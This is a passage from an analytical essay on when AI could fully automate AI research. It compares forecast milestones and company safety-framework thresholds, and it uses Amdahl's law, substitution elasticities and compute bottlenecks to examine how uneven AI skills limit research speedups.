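In an online discussion of the forecast, a reader suggested that a superhuman AI researcher has to outdo all human researchers even at whatever task would otherwise slow it down. One of the forecast's authors disagreed slightly, saying that the AI could be worse at some activities, but not at many and not by much, since overall it has to do the best researcher's job 30 times faster. The reader accepted this on condition that the AI's weak spots didn't limit its overall speed and that adding human researchers would barely help.

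The author's point is a real concession, because speed can make up for a weakness, as low cost can. If an AI thinks 30 times faster than the best researcher but needs five attempts at a proof where she needs one, it finishes in a sixth of the time. So even this demanding milestone doesn't require an AI to surpass everyone at every skill, at least where it can easily make more attempts.

The same discussion covered which skills count. Better models write better fiction, but the reader thought an AI could build them without being a superhuman novelist, since the people who improve a model's fiction needn't be great writers themselves. On this view, a superhuman AI researcher would have to match people in most basic cognitive abilities, including learning from few examples, and could then pick up specialist knowledge as needed. Expertise from outside software and machine learning would hardly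 matter, except perhaps for getting data from people. That leaves far fewer relevant skills, but the threshold still isn't easy to reach, because learning quickly from little data may be one of the last things AI masters.

The AI Futures Project's newer model shortens the list even more. It tracks only coding and research taste, and its superhuman AI researcher is an AI whose taste matches that of the top human researcher. Beyond that are three higher milestones:

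- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher is ahead of the median one.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

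Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest of these milestones to "as good as every human at every skill". It covers more fields than AI research needs, including law and medicine, but the required skill level is slightly lower because matching the top experts is enough. The project says its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for the general milestones are less reliable than its dates for the Automated Coder.

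In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, put his median for the Automated Coder in mid-2032. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. In the second half of 2026, the project's forecasts moved slightly earlier. Kokotajlo judged that events had moved at about 75% of the speed AI 2027 predicted, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. A speed of 60% would put it in early 2028, and extrapolating the uplift in coding gave him a similar answer. A third forecaster gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All three assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would delay the Automated Coder without proving their forecasts wrong.

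### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies set thresholds for a different purpose, to decide when they need stronger precautions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" in some dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A threshold meant to trigger precautions should come well before AI can do without people, and most of the companies' thresholds do.

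The forecasting question *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI Self-improvement?* quotes OpenAI's definition of High. The model's effect must equal that of giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. A model could meet this definition without being able to replace anyone, and a mid-career engineer is far from the best in the world.

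No model in the GPT-5.6 family reached OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra meets it and is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that does, according to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, falls short.

OpenAI used five tests. The models had to:

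- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, from their code and logs;
- write a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than an existing one;
- cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a given accuracy;
- improve a trained model at a specified task, within a fixed budget of time and compute;
- train a model on data from a machine learning competition, which OpenAI then scored against reference solutions.

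OpenAI chose the model's goal in every test. That is reasonable for a threshold about an engineer's assistant, but it makes a High rating weak evidence about research taste. Thezvi thinks the tests give too thin a picture on their own but are good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the models.

OpenAI describes its Critical threshold as full automation of AI research, and either of two signs is enough to meet it. One is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The other is that models improve by a whole generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. The second sign doesn't depend on whether people are still involved. AI 2027 guesses that a superhuman coder would make software progress about five times faster while human scientists still directed the research. That figure leaves out growth in compute, so the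 two measures aren't quite the same. But if the guess is about right, OpenAI could reach its threshold for "fully automated" research while its researchers were still directing the work.

The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that both signs come too late, and that OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational" improvement in a measurable way. The objection about timing seems right for the superhuman scientist, since a company that waited for one would take its strictest precautions only after the AI had overtaken the people meant to check its work. The post proposes stopping when METR's time horizon passes two months, meaning that an AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two months of work. This would be easier to measure, but it leaves open whether people are still needed, since an AI might complete many two-month projects and still depend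 on someone to choose them.

OpenAI is also targeting March 2028 for what it calls an "automated AI researcher". Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Such a system would still have some supervision, so OpenAI could hit the target without reaching even adequacy in Cotra's sense.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose other comparisons in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research was an AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and its higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress. Google DeepMind also had a threshold for acceleration, and its threshold for automation was an AI that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. This is demanding because "any team" includes the best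 one. But the AI only has to equal the team as a whole, so it could make up for poor judgement with better engineering, and it would never have to surpass anyone.

### How the thresholds compare

The order below is approximate, because some thresholds are about speed, some about jobs and some about what happens when people leave.

| Threshold | What it takes | Must the AI surpass every human at every relevant skill? |
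|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Helps each researcher as much as an excellent mid-career engineer would | No, people direct the work |
| Anthropic's entry-level researcher (2025) | Does all the work of a junior remote researcher | No, juniors are the comparison |
| Cotra's adequacy | Research continues without people, however slowly | No, it can be worse at all of them |
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose its software engineers than AI coding | No, and only coding counts |
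| Bostrom's crossover | The system's own actions mainly drive its improvement | No |
| Cotra's parity | Losing the AI hurts more than losing the people | No, people may be better at important subtasks |
| OpenAI's Critical, judged by speed | A generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | No, people may still take part |
| Cotra's earlier "full automation" | Firing all technical staff slows progress by less than 25% | No, but large weaknesses would show |
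| Google DeepMind's automation level (2025) | Does the work of any AI research team at similar cost | Nearly, but equalling the team overall is enough |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI 2027) | Does the best researcher's job 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies | Nearly, with a few small exceptions |
| Cotra's supremacy | Removing the people speeds research up | Nearly, unless people's advantages aren't worth the trouble |
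| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Nearly, and at irrelevant skills too |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes, with rare exceptions |

A great deal could happen in the upper rows before any AI beats everyone at everything, and someone watching only for that threshold would miss it. At parity, a company's AI would matter more to its progress than its entire staff, yet it might be clearly worse than the staff at choosing experiments. At five times the 2024 pace, a company would make five years' worth of progress in one year with people still in charge of the research.

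## How the weakest skill limits the whole

A company can reach parity using an AI that still chooses experiments badly, but that weakness slows its work. As the AI gets faster at everything else, the time people spend choosing experiments becomes a larger share of each project, until it largely determines how long the project takes.

### The last few percent

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them on coding and other work that an AI could do, and 10 on choosing experiments and interpreting results, which it can't do. If the AI does its part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days. People still need their 10 days, so the project takes 10.9 days, a speedup of about 9x. An infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.9 days.

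The general formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work the AI now does, and *s* is how many times faster the AI does it.

| Share of the work AI does (*p*) | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
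| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |
| 100% | 10x | 100x | no limit |

An AI that works 100 times faster speeds up a company's work about 9x if it covers 90% of the tasks. Extending it to 99% raises the speedup to 50x, and covering the last percentage point doubles that to 100x. If the AI instead does 90% of the work only ten times faster, the company can reach 9.2x either by making the AI ten times faster again or by extending it to 99% of the work. The faster AI is then close to its limit of 10x, while the broader one could approach 100x if it became faster.

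The word "every" in "every relevant skill" matters because if people still have to do 1% of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than 100 times faster, however good the AI is at the other 99%.

However, the law is about speed, and it doesn't require the AI to do the last 1% better than people. Suppose the AI does 99% of the work 100 times faster than people, and does the last 1% as well as they do but 30 times faster. The overall speedup is 98x. If the AI needed five attempts at that last part where a person needs one, the overall speedup would still be 86x. So where extra attempts help, the arithmetic supports requiring that an AI be able to do all of the work, but not that it do all of it better than everyone.

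Amdahl's law weights each task by the time it takes, which can differ a lot from its importance. Owen's interviewees said that planning took them little time even though much depended on it. If planning and interpretation take 5% of the hours, leaving them to people limits the speedup to 20x, far above the uplift of about 4x that Anthropic's research staff estimated in March 2026. So for now, a lack of research taste may hurt companies less through delays than through badly chosen experiments, which Amdahl's law leaves out.

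Steve Newman, a software engineer, applied similar reasoning to staff numbers in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). He wrote that when AI reaches human level at half the tasks in AI research, the effect is loosely like doubling the number of researchers, because people can move to the other half. At 90%, it is like having ten times as many researchers. At 100%, the number of chips sets the limit, and he guessed at a factor of 100. He assumed that one organisation could run about 140,000 virtual researchers, who would do the work of perhaps a million people because they work around the clock and waste less time. That is about 100 times the roughly 10,000 people he thought would be contributing to the first such AI. Newman called the numbers "very handwavy".

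The figure for 90% is probably too high, because it assumes that people are just as useful in their new jobs. Someone who has spent ten years making training code run faster may not be especially good at choosing experiments. If a company moves all its engineers to that task, it gets ten times as many suggestions about what to try next, but the number of good suggestions grows by less than that.

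Something like Amdahl's law already seems to apply to ordinary programming. In a 2026 study that MIT Sloan describes, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If coding had become 2.8 times faster and nothing else had changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding was about 36% of the work of producing a release. That share seems plausible, although the calculation is crude because more activity isn't the same as more speed. Downloads didn't keep pace with coding activity either, so some of the extra code may not have been very useful. The researchers expect AI to handle more of the bottlenecks as it improves. An AI company may also have fewer bottlenecks, since an experiment can be useful to its researchers even if no customer installs it.

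### When researchers change how they work

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same amount of each kind of work. Thomas Kwa of METR applied this assumption to the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. If the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, people who spend half their time on other things can at most double the amount of code they produce, however much coding speeds up. An eightfold increase would be possible only if coding had taken up at least seven eighths of the job.

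More likely, people now write code they would once have skipped. A researcher might run an extra check that used to be too much trouble, or build a small tool to plot her results instead of reading through logs. Some of this code saves her thinking time, so easier coding partly makes up for scarce judgement.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is infinite, a company can make up for any shortage of one input with the other at a constant rate. Inputs are complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

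A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, turns this into numbers. For two equally weighted inputs *A* and *B*, with elasticity *σ*:

output = (½*A*^*ρ* + ½*B*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Suppose both inputs start at 1 and *A* rises to 100, perhaps because AI writes code 100 times faster while people still make choices at the same rate. At an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. At an elasticity of 2, *ρ* is ½ and output is (5 + 0.5)², or about 30.

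| Elasticity of substitution | Output after one of two equal inputs rises 100-fold |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 1 | 10x |
| 2 | 30x |
| Infinite | 50.5x |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as Amdahl's law when AI does half the work 100 times faster, because both formulas take a harmonic average, in which the lowest values count most. Output has a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1 but not when it is 1 or higher. At 0.5, even an infinite supply of code would only double output. The case for needing every relevant skill is therefore strong if the skills are complements and much weaker if they are substitutes.

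### Jones's model of AI in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) used this kind of function to work out how much AI could speed up research of any sort. In his model, the speedup depends on what share of the tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. In his main example, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and machines, including AI, begin with half the tasks and a third of the spending.

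In Jones's model, research speeds up only 2.25x if machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, which make up a third of the work. Amdahl's law would give 1.5x. Jones's figure is higher because the laboratory in his model spends the money it saves on the tasks that are still slow. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, and the rest depend on things like microscopes and buildings, the speedup falls to 1.44x.

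The gains are much larger when AI also takes over tasks that people do. An infinitely productive AI speeds research up by at most 4x if it takes over a quarter of those tasks, and by at most 225x if it takes over 90%. For a tenfold speedup, it has to take over at least about half of them, however productive it is. If it takes over 60%, a hundredfold gain in productivity would be enough for that speedup, and at 80% a tenfold gain would be enough.

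Jones also considers a case in which machines take over all the human tasks but are only as good at them as they already were, on average, at their own. Research then speeds up only 2.25x, even though AI has fully replaced the researchers. People who expect a sudden change once AI crosses the threshold must therefore also assume that AI will be far more productive than people by the time it takes over their last task.

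These figures describe the initial jump. Later progress depends on the returns to research effort, which may fall as the easy ideas run out.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats research tasks as complements, and separates two effects of better AI. Efficiency gives a company more AI research from each chip, while capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In this model, each 1% improvement in the technology shrinks that share by a fixed percentage. The share can therefore become tiny but never reach zero, so there is no last skill that AI could master to make human researchers unnecessary. This may be more realistic than assuming such a skill exists, although the model leaves out compute for experiments.

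Jones has some evidence for an elasticity of 0.5. In 2019, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that contributions were complements in every field, with a median elasticity of about 0.5. But they compared teams of different people, and people may combine with machines differently. Jones also argues that a computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much.

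The economics example is persuasive for economics, where a better regression can't produce data that nobody collected, but its implications for AI research are less clear. Jones accepts that AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as software design. AI research looks similar to software design, except that researchers sometimes have to test ideas on thousands of chips.

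Bottlenecks can also arise in the technology that researchers are improving. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, imagine that the cost of building a model comes from two algorithms and that AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half the cost, AI can cut the total by at most half. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up progress for a while, then progress stalls until AI can help with the other part. They think the biggest gains are likely to come where checking a result takes few resources, as in making an existing model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing new models.

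### Waiting for experiments

Even an AI that surpassed everyone at every relevant skill would have to test its ideas on a limited number of chips. Newman cited an estimate that staff made up only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, with hardware making up the rest. If a company replaced its staff with free AI, it could buy about 22% more hardware with the savings. His hypothetical hundredfold workforce would have far more ideas than it could test. He could imagine progress doubling for several years, or AI merely keeping up the existing pace for a bit longer.

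In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are consistent if researchers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%.

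Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many researchers there are. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can last three months or more. If every new model needed such a run and the runs happened one after another, a company could produce at most four generations a year. It might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much either would help.

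A shortage of compute slows people and AI alike, so it is not in itself a reason to keep people. But it could stop even a brilliant AI from speeding research up much. The usual reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how this could work. People or AI can put more labour into designing experiments carefully, picking the most promising ones and refining them at small scale before running a large test.

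Choosing better experiments can increase a researcher's successes only so far. If one experiment in five now succeeds, a researcher who never chose a failure would get five times as many successes from the same chips. To go further, she would have to make each experiment more valuable or run it with less compute.

Learning more from small experiments could help much more. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts what will happen in the largest models, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would need. Researchers already make some predictions from very small models, as Chan and colleagues point out, and AI might learn to make better ones. But small tests can miss what matters at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu show that if AI extrapolates no better than people do, this saving is a one-off that doesn't remove the bottleneck. The reply therefore depends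 on AI continuing to get better at predicting large models from small ones. In the version of their model where research needs near-frontier experiments, more efficient training methods don't help by themselves, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the frontier model by the same factor.

### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity between research compute and labour, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of compute to staff by a percentage equal to the elasticity.

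Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From these changes, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that compute and staff are good substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need a number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. Because those models had grown so much, each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

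With equal weights and a fixed supply of compute, a hundredfold increase in research labour would raise output about 35-fold at the first elasticity, but would not raise it at all at an elasticity of zero.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. A wrong fraction would matter little if it stayed constant, but a changing one could make both estimates badly wrong. The assumption is especially problematic for the second estimate because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which makes it hard to learn from the data how companies trade experiments for staff. The first estimate is also doubtful because taking the size of the largest models into account changed the result,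 which shouldn't have happened if the estimate described research correctly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others a year later, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence on compute as mixed. The key unknown for both groups is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

More recently, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR added that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most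 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

METR also estimated that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that compute for experiments matters too. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their ideas. After accounting for compute used in experiments, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

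Tadepalli illustrates the point with a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. With the same chips, a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress about 13 times faster, and a fourfold increase would roughly double it. He says his conclusion doesn't depend on this formula. If he is right, Anthropic's acceleration is a poor guide to what AI would do for a company that couldn't get more chips.

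AI companies could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of reassigning people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expect little from either alone and a lot from both together, labour and compute are complements, and compute would still limit the progress of a company with superhuman researchers.

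## Why an AI's abilities are uneven, and what that does to the threshold

Bottlenecks matter because an AI's abilities don't all improve at the same pace. *From AGI to ASI* mentions that AI runs have constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Yet a model that a researcher corrects on Monday may make the same mistake on Friday. People in the field call such uneven abilities "jagged". Much of the unevenness comes from how developers build and train models, so there is little reason to expect every relevant skill to reach human level at about the same time.

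### Copying, speed, recall and checking

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A company can copy the file exactly, and every copy starts with everything the original learned in training. The company can also copy a system's state partway through a job. If an agent has spent ten hours learning its way around a complicated experiment, the company can save it at that point, start fifty copies that each try a different next step, and discard the ones that make no progress. Because the copies share the same weights, they can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that training would make to each of them, whereas human researchers have to explain what they learned in words.

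A model's speed comes from its hardware. More chips let it follow more lines of thought at once, and faster chips let it finish each one sooner. *From AGI to ASI* points out that today's models can take in several books in seconds and that this kind of advantage grows as computers improve. Better computers help human researchers too, but researchers can't add neurons to their brains the way a model can be given more chips.

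Models can recall so much because they train on a large amount of text and their weights store a good deal of it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer, suggests that a model may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined.

A model can check code tirelessly because each new request starts from the same weights, with no boredom carried over from the previous one. If a company splits a large program into ten thousand pieces and asks a model to check each, the last piece gets the same attention as the first. That doesn't make the checking accurate, since copies of the same model may all miss the same kind of bug.

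### Learning and long-run judgement

Models learn slowly from examples in training because their weights change only slightly at a time. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as people. This inefficiency matters less because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Within a session, a model can also learn a new pattern from a few examples in its instructions without changing its weights, and models have been getting better at this.

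It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is permanent. When a game-playing program can easily play more games against itself, its developers have little reason to make it learn from fewer. Larger networks also tend to need fewer examples, and the networks in use are still much smaller than a brain.

Learning on the job is a separate problem. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so using the model doesn't change them. They can't just leave training switched on, because new learning overwrites old learning. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, was first seen in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still happens in large ones. The brain seems to avoid it by dividing learning between two regions. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes gradually, more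 like an artificial network.

Learning on the job matters a lot in research. Patel mentions a common view among employers that new staff take six months or more to become worth employing. During that time, a researcher might learn which of the company's tests give misleading results, or what went wrong the last time somebody tried a particular idea. A model with fixed weights starts each task without this knowledge unless someone provides it.

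The natural place for a project's history is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. But the window is limited, partly because the computation for attention grows quickly with the length of the text. In a long project, an agent eventually has to drop or summarise its earlier work, and it may lose a detail that would have explained an odd result a month later.

The limited window weakens an AI's long-run judgement, and so does a lack of suitable training. Patel argues that a task is easy to train on if a computer can check the outcome and the task is "grindable", meaning a thousand agents can attempt identical copies of it. Adding a missing feature to a program meets both conditions. Ordering goods from a shopping website meets only the first, because the site would soon block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. By this standard, choosing a research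 direction looks even harder to train, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and nobody can rerun that year a thousand times.

AI also has few examples of human reasoning to imitate. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) traces jaggedness to this gap in the training data, which record what people wrote or did but seldom the thinking behind it. A typical paper describes the experiment that worked, but not the ideas the researcher dropped in the first week or why she doubted them. Mineault and colleagues propose training on recordings of people thinking aloud, on eye movements and on brain activity. This is speculative, since large datasets of that kind don't exist for the abilities that AI lacks.

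They think one missing ability is metacognition, which means noticing that your approach isn't working and changing it. Without it, small errors add up. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and nobody repairs the failures, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1%.

Mineault and colleagues looked for this pattern by dividing the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. A constant rate of failure gives a ratio of about 0.3, as they found for GPT-3. The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards and 0.04 for people.

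Suppose a person and a recent model both succeed half the time at 16-hour tasks. If their success rates follow a standard curve (the Weibull) with these ratios, the model would complete about 85% of two-hour tasks and the person only 72%. At 160 hours, roughly a month of work, the model would succeed about 3% of the time and the person 21%. So the same model could look better or worse than a person depending on the length of the task. The human figure may be misleading, because mixing strong and weak performers flattens the curve even if no individual is good at recovering from mistakes. Still, the models' ratio has barely changed since GPT-4, while the length of task they complete half the time has grown 240-fold, from four minutes to 16 hours.

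### Would an AI need to take notes?

Before large language models, some participants in an online discussion about self-improving AI argued over which of these strengths a human-level AI would have. A programmer complained that people kept assuming such an AI would be brilliant with software because it was made of software. By the same logic, people would be expert genetic engineers because they are made of DNA.

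Models are good at programming because they trained on a great deal of code and because a computer can check whether code works. Being software gives them no special insight into code. A model answering a question can't look up its own weights, any more than a person can inspect their own neurons, and billions of unlabelled numbers wouldn't tell it much anyway. Being software does help AI research, since anyone can copy a model, alter the copy and see what happens, but human researchers can run the same experiment.

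Another participant gave a better reason to expect great programming ability. Computers already had a vastly larger working memory than people, so a human-level AI would have that memory in addition to every human ability. It could check every line of a program for possible reuse, or trace every place that might call a given function. People can do this in principle, but it takes a lot of working memory and is extremely boring.

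The programmer answered that it would depend on the design. If the first human-level AIs were massive neural networks, they might have about as much working memory as a person and have to take notes, as people do.

Today's models are massive neural networks, and they do rely on notes, but the programmer guessed wrong about their capacity. A model's context window can hold several books or a large part of a program, far more than anyone can keep in their head. So the optimist was right about work that fits in the window, and the programmer was right about the rest.

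Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory in *A Definition of AGI*. They consider long context windows a poor substitute because relying on them takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Patel describes the opposite hope, that windows will grow large enough to hold six months of experience on the job, so that nobody will need to change the model's weights.

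Written notes are a third possibility. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights kept an external memory of which attempts had succeeded and what corrections it had received. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. The memory also let agents solve 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

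*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns, however, that a rule an agent noted while fixing one type of bug can turn up in its instructions for a different type, where it doesn't apply. An agent therefore has to judge when a lesson is relevant, and that judgment is a large part of what people gain from experience. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) suggests combining the two approaches by training agents further, so that they make better use of the experience they have kept.

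### When the weakest skill catches up last

If an AI has to be at least as good as the best human at every relevant skill, it passes only when its weakest skill reaches that level. By then, its other skills will have improved too. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, concluded that the first machine to match people at every skill will be much better than they are at many of them, and may seem "very super-human" rather than human-level.

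If an AI has three relevant skills, at 50, 10 and 0.3 times the best human's level, and all three double every year, the weakest will take log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.7 years to catch up with the best human. All three grow by a factor of about 3.3 in that time, so when the AI passes the test, its strongest skill is at about 167 times the best human's level and its second at about 33 times.

The assumption that every skill doubles at the same rate is convenient but probably false. The table shows what happens if the weakest skill improves at a different rate from the others.

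| How the skills improve | Time until the AI passes | Strongest skill then | Second skill then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All double every year | 1.7 years | 167 | 33 |
| The weakest takes two years to double | 3.5 years | 556 | 111 |
| The weakest doubles every six months | 0.9 years | 91 | 18 |
| Only the weakest improves, doubling every year | 1.7 years | 50 | 10 |

Even if a company puts all its effort into the weak skill and the others stand still, the AI has a lead of 50 in one skill and 10 in another when it passes. The lead is smaller if the company shifts effort to the weak skill sooner, and larger if that skill is weak because it is hard to train. Research taste may well be weak for that reason, because there is little suitable training data.

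But an AI with a large lead in most skills can have a much smaller lead at the whole job. Suppose the numbers are speeds at three tasks that each take a third of a person's time. By Amdahl's law, the AI in the first row works only 2.9 times as fast as the best human when it passes the test, despite being 167 times as fast at one task. It can't exceed 3 times until its weakest skill rises above human level. By the same calculation, it starts at 0.87 times human speed, so it would overtake the best human at the whole job after about ten weeks, a year and a half before it passed the test.

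So the AI reaches the threshold late in this example, and crossing it isn't dramatic. People who expect a sudden change are right that the AI will be far ahead in most respects by then, but they need a reason other than its uneven abilities to think that its speed at the whole job will jump. The AI does have a large reserve of ability that becomes useful as its weakest skill improves. In the example, raising that skill from 1 to 10 would take the AI from 2.9 to about 22 times human speed, even if nothing else changed.

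Some strengths also stop being worth increasing. An AI that already finds every bug in a program can't find 167 times as many. And it isn't clear what 50 times the best person's judgement would mean, so the arithmetic works best for things like speed, where multiples have an obvious meaning.

### Doing the job without the human skill

The example assumes that the AI needs the same three skills as a person, but a machine with a different design may not. The best human chess players rely heavily on intuition to decide which few moves deserve thought. Deep Blue had little like this intuition, but it beat a grandmaster by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Someone who thought a computer would need a grandmaster's intuition to win would have expected that victory too late.

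AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, did not need another human skill, the ability to learn from few examples. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes how it reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without using any human games or the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. A person improves far more over a thousand games than such a program does, but the program could play as many games as it needed.

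In parts of AI research, an AI can also make up for poor instincts about which experiment to run by running many of them, but only where each one takes little time and compute. It can work around other weaknesses by taking notes instead of updating its own weights, or by starting fifty copies of itself instead of choosing the right next step.

Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like these "capability contortions" and think these give a brittle illusion of general ability. Their test of general intelligence covers ten human abilities taken from psychology, and they argue that an artificial mind, like an engine, is ultimately limited by its weakest part. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities that evolution happened to favour, and says there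 is no reason for the most capable machines to have the same ones. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, rather than checking a list of skills.

For the threshold, the second view seems closer to right. A company that wants research done won't care whether its AI remembers last month's experiments or reads about them in a file, as long as the next experiment is good. If the file works, human-like long-term memory was never a relevant skill for that AI. The objection about brittleness still has some force, because a workaround that is good enough for a day's work may fail over a year, and a company might not find out until it had laid off its researchers.

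A list of human abilities is therefore a useful guide to where an AI may fail, but a bad pass mark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes another list of ten, acknowledges that AI already has abilities no human has, such as sensing its surroundings with laser pulses, and that much remains unknown about how a weakness in one faculty affects real-world performance. A human checklist can also miss failings that people don't have, such as many copies of one model all making the same mistake at once.

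### Einstein, the village idiot and the details

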